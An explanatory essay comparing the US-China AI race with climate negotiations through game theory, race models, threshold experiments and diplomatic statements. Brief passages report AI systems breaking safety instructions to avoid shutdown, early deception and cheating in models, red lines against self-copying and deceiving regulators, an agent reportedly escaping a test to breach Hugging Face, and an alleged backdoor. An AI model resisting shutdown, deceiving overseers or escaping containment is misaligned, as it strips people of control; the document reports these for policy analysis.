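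Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They imagine a US government on the verge of building superintelligence. If it builds, it sees a 10% chance of losing control of the system. If it does not, it sees a 20% chance that China will build, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, since 10% is the smaller risk. But if it came to believe that the chance of China building was only 5%, it would stop for the same reason.

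Other researchers disagree about which game this is. Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by another RAND author, Root (2026), finds that adding catastrophic risk to such a game could create conditions for cooperation. Both views can be right under their own assumptions, since the same payoffs produce either game depending on p. Any negotiation therefore depends heavily on what each government believes about p.

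Whether a country gains by breaking an AI agreement also depends on the size of the winner's advantage. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W is the winner's advantage. A winner that raced has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose that the two countries are evenly matched and that a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. By the paper's definitions, racing against a rival that has paused is then better than pausing only if W is above 0.3, even if racing makes victory certain. If racing raises the chance of victory only to 75%, W has to be above 0.45.

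### Sudden betrayal

States cooperate more readily on trade than on arms, though no world government enforces either kind of agreement. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, attributes much of the difference to the harm betrayal can do. A state whose trading partner breaks a promise loses some sales and can raise its own tariffs in reply, but a state betrayed on a security matter may suffer grave losses before it can respond. Governments can usually survive even sudden economic shocks, such as Lipson's example of the US decision on 15 August 1971 to stop converting dollars into gold.

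Lipson built on Jervis's finding, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), that states are more likely to cooperate when they lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others. Climate agreements mostly meet these conditions. Both times the United States left the Paris Agreement, China lost a partner in cutting emissions but became no easier to invade or blackmail, and it had at least a year's notice. An AI agreement might meet neither condition. The country that cheated might gain a great deal, and the other might learn of the breach only when it faced a much stronger opponent.

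Repeated play helps protect a climate agreement, but a decisive victory in AI would also remove that protection. Lipson drew on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's finding that selfish players can benefit from cooperating if they expect to meet again, while players who meet only once do best by defecting. A country that had won lasting military dominance would have little to fear from later rounds. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post that sets out payoff tables for both problems, makes this its main argument. It argues that climate change will turn from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt as the damage mounts, while the AI race will remain a prisoner's dilemma because whoever reaches AGI first "locks in" the result.

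The post is persuasive about an AI system that would decide the contest all at once, but most AI competition so far has had many rounds. Companies release new models every few months, and a country that falls behind in one round can catch up in another. An agreement on testing new models, for example, would give each side many chances to punish a breach. Lipson's argument applies fully only if one of those rounds might decide the contest permanently.

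### Relative gains

A government may also reject a bargain that would leave it better off, because its rival would gain more. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that scholars optimistic about international institutions had overlooked this concern with relative gains. In his view, states fear both that a partner will cheat and that a partner who keeps the bargain will later use the strength it gained against them.

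Suppose that each country in the AI game subtracts a quarter of its rival's payoff from its own. At a risk of 30%, joint restraint was worth 60 to each country and is now worth 60 − 15, or 45. Racing alone was worth 40 to the racer and −30 to its rival, so it is now worth 40 + 7.5, or 47.5, to the racer. Each country again does better by cheating if the other holds back, so the stag hunt has turned back into a prisoner's dilemma. If a government cared only about its lead, a disaster that lowered both countries' payoffs by 100 would not count as a loss. Few leaders can be that indifferent to their own country's ruin, but even a modest concern for relative gains makes them more willing to risk it.

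In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two rivals, but found that they matter much less if the game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. The example fits this finding only when the risk is well above the threshold. At a risk of 50%, a country would have to subtract more than half of its rival's payoff from its own before cheating became attractive. Snidal also found that the problem shrinks as the number of competitors grows. This favours climate talks, which have nearly 200 parties, so no two can consider only each other. The contest over frontier AI is close to the two-country case.

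Powell (1991) argues in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* that even a state that cares only about its own welfare has to watch a rival's gains if the rival could use them to attack successfully later. The state can ignore those gains if force isn't worth using. A country that burns cheap coal may grow a little faster and eventually buy more weapons, but the effect is slow and weak. AI that found flaws in an enemy's computer networks or planned military operations would be useful in a war immediately.

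In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that the United States and China both want humanity to survive and can both profit from better AI, but their interests conflict over how power is distributed in the wide range of outcomes between utopia and extinction. If Washington uses AI mainly to seek military supremacy or stir up dissent inside China, they argue, Beijing is more likely to see American AI as a threat to its rule and to cut corners on safety. How a government uses its lead in AI can therefore ease or worsen its rival's concern about relative gains.

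### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In the games so far, each country either races or holds back. In practice, a developer that races can also choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled that choice.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner succeeds, it gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a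 rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n equal teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e on average, where e is the enmity between teams, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team was going to win anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain and loss are equal, at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the team keeps full safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with more teams or more enmity and falls as capability matters more relative to risk-taking.

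Armstrong and colleagues also worked out formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
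| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row of the table. But extra teams can reduce the danger in a case the table doesn't show, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. The model is still a reason to prefer a few developers to many. However, if governments took over their countries' companies, they might reduce the number of teams but increase the enmity between them.

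Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. When enmity is low and μ is small, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. But on the whole, the model suggests that closely monitoring a rival's progress could lead teams to take more risks.

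That result weakens the case for the United States and China to share information, but it applies only to a race without an agreement, in which the teams choose their safety once and cannot promise restraint or answer a breach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that adjust their speed over time while safety research gradually advances. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises their finding that low risk sustains perpetual racing, high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to pace themselves. A firm willing to slow down if its rival does needs to see whether the rival has slowed. So although information about capability may be harmful while two countries are racing, they may need it once they want to stop.

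In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evenly matched firms both pause when their AI is only a little ahead of safety research, but race when it is far ahead. They may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop AI. If the same holds for countries, an agreement would be easier to reach before AI gets far ahead of safety research.

This problem doesn't arise with emissions. A country that learns how much coal its neighbour burns has no new reason to burn more itself, because there is no advantage in burning coal first.

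### What Washington and Beijing expect to gain

The Trump administration says it expects military and economic benefits from leading in AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", promises the winner economic competitiveness and national security (Werbach 2025, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*). In September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues cite as evidence of how far the idea of a race has spread. The idea had reached Congress by November 2024, when its US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at most mental tasks.

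The expected prize also explains why Trump is reluctant to add guardrails. Ten days before the Washington summit of September 2026, he said that winning would itself help deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

China's government also expects gains from AI, though it talks less about AI as a race to be won. Its AI+ plan, published shortly after the American one, calls AI "a new focus of international competition and a powerful engine of economic development", and Xi has urged the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. Werbach, who teaches at the Wharton School, concludes that Beijing treats AI as a means to other ends. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon.

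Some of the most dangerous AI abilities are also ones that armed forces and intelligence agencies want. Werbach lists cyberattacks that exploit unknown software flaws, AI persuasive enough to recruit agents, and methods of disrupting an enemy's AI systems. He thinks neither country is likely to give these up. An AI agreement covering them would require both countries to give up military and intelligence advantages, which climate agreements have never required because carbon dioxide itself gives no army an advantage.

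This does not prove that both governments are racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is trying to get there first, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes that story "almost entirely" to people associated with the United States. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which would be strange behaviour in a race for world dominance. The evidence supports a moderate V for both countries, and an enormous V mainly for some people in American politics and industry.

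But a government can act on a mistaken belief that the prize exists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists the assumptions behind the case for racing, including that AI will give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage and that some other country is racing or soon will be. If Chinese leaders believe that Washington holds both assumptions, they have a reason to race even if they hold neither themselves.

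### Would the winner keep the prize?

One reply is that a country that cheated would gain nothing. Katzke and Futerman argue this from the assumptions of people who favour an American race. For superintelligence to give one country a decisive military advantage, it would have to improve too fast for any rival to keep up, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. But developers would have very little time to learn how to control a system that improved so fast. If they failed, they and their government would face an opponent stronger than any army. The risk of losing the military advantage therefore grows with its expected size.

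They add that the rival would act before the system was finished. If its spies could steal the work, the leader would soon lose its lead. If they could not, the rival might attack data centres or chip factories. And if the project did succeed, the few people who controlled it would have the means to overthrow their own country's democracy. V is therefore smaller than it looks, and p is larger.

This is a good answer to somewho expects a sudden leap to superintelligence, but it is less effective against a government that wants an ordinary advantage, such as better cyber weapons. Suppose that cheating is worth only 70, keeping the agreement is worth 60, and a catastrophe is worth −100. Cheating is then the better choice if the risk of catastrophe is below about 5.9%, as it would be if a modest breach carried a risk of only 1%. Small violations may therefore tempt governments that would never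 gamble on superintelligence.

Supporters of racing respond that a large lead would give a country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to make its AI safe, and Trump made a simpler version of this argument when he said that winning would help with the risks. The race model partly supports the argument, since the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, but it takes full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as e. Real leads have been short. Brundage and Werner put China only months behind the best American systems in 2025 and argued that export controls could delay it but not stop it. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety.

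It is also unclear whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that countermeasures could protect submarines and missiles even against superintelligence. If he is right, the victim of a broken agreement could still threaten to retaliate, which would make an AI agreement a little more like a climate one.

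### The clean-energy race

Countries also compete to sell clean technology, so climate policy is not only a burden that each would like to leave to the others. By 2022, China's share of every main stage of solar panel manufacturing exceeded 80%, according to the International Energy Agency. The United States responded that year with large tax credits for its own clean-energy factories, and in 2024 it raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100%. Governments worry about relative gains in climate policy too, and about relying on a rival for batteries and minerals.

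But competing in this race reduces the shared danger. In the climate game, suppose that any country that cuts its emissions also gains an industrial benefit of 2. If the other country does nothing, cutting is now worth −1 + 2 = 1, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the other country cuts, cutting is worth 3 and free-riding is worth 2. Each country does better by cutting whatever the other does, so the dilemma disappears. Real industrial benefits vary, and tariffs make clean technology more expensive for the countries that impose them. Even so, a country that loses the race can buy the winner's solar panels and burn less coal.

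Parts of the AI contest work in the same way. Brundage and Werner note that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Trump called it a wake-up call for American companies but also said that Americans would benefit from its efficiency. They also argue that a reputation for safety could make American AI more attractive abroad. If buyers prefer models that resist hackers and follow instructions, companies have a reason to compete on safety. But this incentive covers only some kinds of safety. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, but they have much less reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a biological weapon.

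## Do the two governments agree on what the danger is?

The two governments agree in part. American and Chinese officials both say they want to keep advanced AI out of the hands of terrorists and criminals. Chinese leaders also talk about losing control of AI, while American officials say more about cyberattacks and about losing the race to China. The two governments spent decades approving the same scientific summaries on climate change, but they have approved nothing similar on AI.

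### The science behind climate talks

Climate negotiators can start from a cause that has been measured. Scientists have monitored carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and they can estimate the world's average temperature back to 1850 from thermometer records. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews this evidence for governments, and its 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* on the physical science calls it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet. The summary puts the warming at about 1.1°C since the late nineteenth century and estimates that every further 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C. Negotiators can use those figures to convert a temperature limit into a limit on emissions.

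Governments also help decide the wording. Scientists draft each summary, and government delegates then discuss it line by line until they agree on the text, with the authors present to keep it consistent with the evidence. The IPCC (2024) calls this "approval". Delegates review longer texts less closely, "adopting" a synthesis report section by section and "accepting" the full underlying chapters without debating each line. According to the book chapter *Governmental Approval*, Rajendra Pachauri, a former IPCC chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". A government that has approved a finding cannot easily dispute it at the next negotiation.

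The drawback is that governments can weaken the text. In March 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report. The United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among those that weakened it, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*.

Agreement on the science also does not guarantee that a government will keep cooperating. On 7 January 2026, the Trump administration announced that it was leaving 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*. The United States had taken part in the IPCC for more than three decades.

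### Two scientific reports on AI

AI has two rough counterparts to the IPCC. The British government commissions the *International AI Safety Report*, and the United Nations has a scientific panel on AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
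| **Authors** | Scientists, whom governments and observer organisations nominate | About 100 experts | 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity |
| **Role of governments** | Approve each summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who give technical feedback | Appointed the members, but do not edit the text |
| **Latest main output** | Sixth assessment, completed in 2023 | Second edition, February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
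| **United States** | Leaving | Backed the first edition but not the second | Voted against the members' appointment; two American members |
| **China** | Takes part | Has an adviser on the panel | Voted for the members' appointment; two Chinese members |

The advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* come from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They comment on the science, and the report endorses no policy. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* does not list the United States among the countries that nominated advisers.

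The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members to serve until February 2029. The vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate", according to the Associated Press in Newsday. The United States still sent a White House adviser to the July meeting in Geneva where the panel presented its findings. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth.

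The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that some AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists it may be too late. The panel makes no policy recommendations, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

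China has given up little by supporting both projects so far, because neither requires governments to approve any of the text. Neither Beijing nor Washington has had to decide whether it would accept a statement about loss of control. An IPCC-style procedure would require both governments to decide, but it might be too slow. The IPCC's last full assessment took about eight years, while the UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months.

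### The Barrett and Dannenberg experiments

Even an approved report may leave governments unsure how close they are to disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how much that matters by having 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game in groups of ten.

Each player started with €11 and could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each player. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15, though a separate €20 fund ensured that nobody lost money overall. Before contributing, the players made non-binding proposals for the group's total and non-binding pledges of their own.

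In one version, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 from each of the ten players. If all ten give 15, each ends up with €12.50. If one gives nothing and the rest still give 15, the group misses the threshold and that player ends up with €2.75. As in a stag hunt, a player who cheats while everyone else cooperates is worse off for it.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and players learned the exact number only after they had paid. Within that range, one more €1 chip lowers each player's chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. With the €0.05 return, the chip is worth €0.20 to each player and €2 to the group, but it costs the buyer €1, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

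| What the players knew | Average proposal for the group | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss of €10–20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold of 100–200, loss of €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold of 100–200, loss of €10–20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm it. Players who did not know the threshold proposed more than those who did, but gave about half as much. Among players who knew it, 98% gave at least what they had pledged, and each of the two failures happened because one player broke a promise.

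Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping*. Suppose everyone else gives enough to be safe. A player who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95 after losing the €0.05 return, but raises the chance of losing €15 by 1 divided by the width of the range in chips. Holding back therefore pays once the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

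| Possible thresholds | Players who gave at least what they had pledged | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

The results fit the prediction well. The other six groups in the 145–155 game still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, while every group in the 140–160 game suffered it. The follow-up counts 500 students, but its figures for the first and last rows match those from 2012, so those two rows probably come from the same groups rather than a new test.

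### Is AI a case of an unknown threshold?

AI looks like the games in which cooperation collapsed, except that even less is known about the threshold. The students knew that one existed and roughly where it was. Nobody knows at what level of capability developers might lose control of an AI system, or how best to measure how close they are to it, and some officials doubt that the danger is real. Groups still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments.

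Governments have begun to set their own thresholds. South Korean rules, a Chinese standards framework and a draft bill in the US Congress all single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ computing operations or more, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a security policy centre in Geneva. Companies can tell from such a threshold which models will face scrutiny, but it does not mark where the danger starts. Developers can slightly exceed it without any visible harm, so it lacks the deterrent effect of the known threshold in the experiment.

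However, a larger loss could change the result. In the game with thresholds from 100 to 200, buying the extra chip would have been in each player's own interest if the loss had been at least €95 instead of €15. Barrett and Dannenberg did not run that version, so the €95 figure comes only from their formula. Leaders who considered an AI catastrophe that much worse than restraint might keep an agreement despite wide uncertainty about the threshold. The governments' beliefs about the severity of a catastrophe therefore matter more than such beliefs did in the laboratory.

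Students are also a poor substitute for states. They played only once, anonymously and for small sums, and could not punish cheating, whereas governments meet repeatedly and can retaliate. On the other hand, the students were equals who gained nothing from a rival's weakness, and they had no national position to defend because the instructions never mentioned climate change. Having two main countries in AI talks instead of ten players would not necessarily help, because the number of players does not appear in the formula for the dividing line.

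Environment for Development's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed* reports that the economists concede real negotiations are more complex but maintain that the incentive problem is the same. They advise against relying on fear of the threshold and recommend building penalties into the treaty, as governments did when they restricted trade with countries outside the Montreal Protocol. If an AI agreement needs penalties too, the two governments must agree on what counts as a breach, even if they don't share exactly the same fear.

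### Comparing American and Chinese documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared what the two countries' governments and companies had written about AI. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which they read in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by type of risk and type of rule, and two of the researchers independently judged how far the countries' views overlapped.

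| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| **Moderate** | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; failure in unusual conditions; opaque models | Testing models; outside audits; licensing or registration; labelling AI-generated content |
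| **Weak** | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and compute; liability |

The areas of strong overlap between the two sides mostly concern ordinary product quality. Catastrophic risk falls under "dangerous capabilities", where the overlap is moderate and the details differ. Both sides worried about chemical and biological weapons, but a Chinese standards committee mentioned them in one draft and dropped them from a later one. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals under "content security", a heading that also covered gambling and pornography. American documents also contained much more about AI that copies itself or evades human control.

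Siddiqui and colleagues note that their American evidence relies heavily on Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. China's position has changed too. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 meeting whose participants noted that the categories of the *International AI Safety Report* (misuse, malfunction and systemic risks) now appear in Chinese AI law. Siddiqui and colleagues' study is therefore a good guide to what each country had put on paper by early 2024, but a weaker guide to their positions now.

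*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by experts and officials in both countries. It quotes computer scientists at Peking University who expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, to end in catastrophe by default. In the United States, four senators warned that AI might help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that such views existed in both countries but not how common they were. They also found that Chinese standards treat AI output that might "incite the subversion of state power" as a security risk, a concern with no American equivalent.

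### Statements signed by both sides

Scientists from the two countries have gone further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that began in 2023, have brought together Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang with Western ones such as Bengio and Stuart Russell. Wasil and Durgin report that in their first statement, the scientists asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The scientists also proposed red lines and said any system that crossed them should be shut down immediately. In a second statement, from Beijing in 2024, they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and proposed red lines that included AI copying itself or deceiving regulators.

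A red line of this kind is an attempt to agree on a threshold before scientists have identified one. It specifies a behaviour that outsiders can test for, which is more useful to negotiators than a general fear of superintelligence. But the signatories signed on their own behalf, and neither government has adopted the list.

Both governments have endorsed a weaker statement, the Bletchley Declaration, at the British AI summit of 2023. It says that substantial risks may arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control". It is the clearest text on catastrophic risk that both countries have signed. However, the US signed it under Biden, and China did not join the governments' statement at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024.

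### What leaders said in 2026

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University's security research centre, sees signs that the two governments are converging. According to Xiao, Xi devoted one of the four parts of his July speech in Shanghai to AI safety and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In June, Trump signed an executive order and a presidential memorandum that treat advanced AI as a matter of national security.

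But the two leaders emphasize different things. The executive order, which is mainly about cybersecurity, asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to the most advanced models before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep such models from terrorists and other rogue actors. A month earlier he had told the *Wall Street Journal*, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." Trump has argued that winning would help with the risks, while Xi has both warned about control and complained about American restrictions.

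Each government also regards the other as part of the danger. American officials worry about Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, because criminals can use them too. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). A scholar at the same Tsinghua centre goes further in the Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk*, arguing that climate change has measurable indicators but nobody can prove which AI risk is the greatest, so countries compete to have their own definition accepted as science.

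That is too sweeping, because experiments can show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, whatever the nationality of the person running them. But the scholar is right that the choice of risk favours some countries over others. The talks would centre on American companies if they focused on the most capable models, and on Chinese companies if they focused on models that anyone can download.

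Misuse by terrorists and criminals is the least disputed danger, and Xiao recommends starting with it. Neither government wants such groups to have dangerous AI, and a rule to prevent that would not require either country to give up a weapon. Loss of control is harder to discuss because the natural remedy is to limit what the leading developers may build.

### Is China's concern sincere?

Some Americans doubt that Beijing's stated concerns are sincere. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests that they are performative and serve "to make the Americans look bad", according to *The Economist*'s *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026). People familiar with the 2024 talks in Geneva told the magazine that Washington sent security officials and technical experts, while Beijing sent political officials who would not discuss AI safety until the United States lifted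 its controls on chip exports. Chinese companies have also been less careful than American ones. The documents released with DeepSeek's V4 model in April 2026 left out safeguards common in American laboratories. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures that Thorbecke cites.

Thorbecke replies that Beijing already takes the risks seriously and mainly needs to be persuaded that AI safety is not a pretext for holding China back. She points out that Chinese regulators' main concern has shifted from what AI systems might say to what they might do. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, said at an event in the US Capitol in April, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not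 safe."

Neither set of facts settles the question. The Geneva talks show that Beijing wanted chips more than a conversation about safety, but a government can fear AI and still try to get something in return for discussing it. The growth in research is evidence about Chinese scientists, and much weaker evidence about the leadership. Careless companies don't prove that their government is insincere either. If they did, the US government would be insincere too, because American laboratories warn of disaster while they race each other.

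Self-interest is probably a better guide than sincerity to what each government will do about AI safety. The Communist Party has spent decades making sure that no organisation in China escapes its control, and it has obvious reasons not to want an AI system that does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, also expects self-interest to drive each side's decisions on safety. Beijing could show that its concern is real by taking a costly step, such as imposing a rule that delayed a profitable model until it passed a test for dangerous capabilities. Xiao concedes that Beijing had not even published a clear agenda for the dialogue by early September.

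### Gradual harm and sudden harm

Climate change has become harder to ignore every year. In Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire*, the climate scientist Robert Kopp says that people need only open a newspaper to see its effects. Disasters can also push governments to act, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, after which New York City spent heavily on protection. Governments have had decades to watch the damage grow and correct their policies, though they have often failed to do so.

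An AI catastrophe might come without such warning. A model could seem safe until it gained a new ability, or until someone used it to start an epidemic. If small failures come first, they could influence AI policy as heatwaves and floods have influenced climate policy. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Bengio said in February that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He was referring to early signs of deception and cheating in advanced models.

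Two events in 2026 got attention in both countries. In April, the American company Anthropic said that it could not release its Mythos model to the public because the model was too good at finding security flaws. Chinese state media were sceptical at first but then wrote of the model's "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities". By July, a test at OpenAI had led to a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Xiao describes an AI agent that reportedly escaped from the test, and says that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. Tanner and colleagues' meeting summary includes an account that OpenAI researchers caused the breach while testing unreleased models.

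The timing suggests these events had some effect. Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue a month after the Mythos announcement, and to a channel for reporting incidents about two months after the Hugging Face breach. The breach was also a good argument for such a channel, since fixing the American failure required a Chinese tool.

But unlike a heatwave, an AI incident can also reveal how far ahead a rival is. Chinese officials who read about Mythos learned that AI was becoming dangerous, but also that an American company had a powerful new means of attack, which gave China a reason to speed up its own AI development. Security problems also increased distrust between the two countries. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. US officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese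 models.

Some participants in the July meeting thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only when they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, while others thought recent American releases had already begun to change their minds. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University thinks it usually takes "a tragic accident" to create real momentum, and cites the international standards that followed the Bhopal chemical disaster of 1984 and the Chernobyl meltdown of 1986. Mythos and the Hugging Face breach were far smaller in scale than either disaster.

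## Can dangerous uses of AI be restricted without restricting useful ones?

Companies and governments can restrict some dangerous uses of AI, but so far this has meant restricting useful ones as well. A request to find security flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. Climate negotiators mostly avoid this problem. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from a hospital boiler or an army tank, so an agreement can limit the total without asking why anyone burned the fuel.

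### Vaynman and Volpe's theory of dual-use technology

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Almost every technology fits this definition, including many that governments have agreed to limit, so negotiators learn little from the label alone. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed two scales for judging which dual-use technologies are easier to limit.

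Their first scale is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A battleship's heavy armour and large guns distinguish it from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The second scale is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Nuclear technology has a few important uses in a few places, while aircraft have hundreds of uses everywhere.

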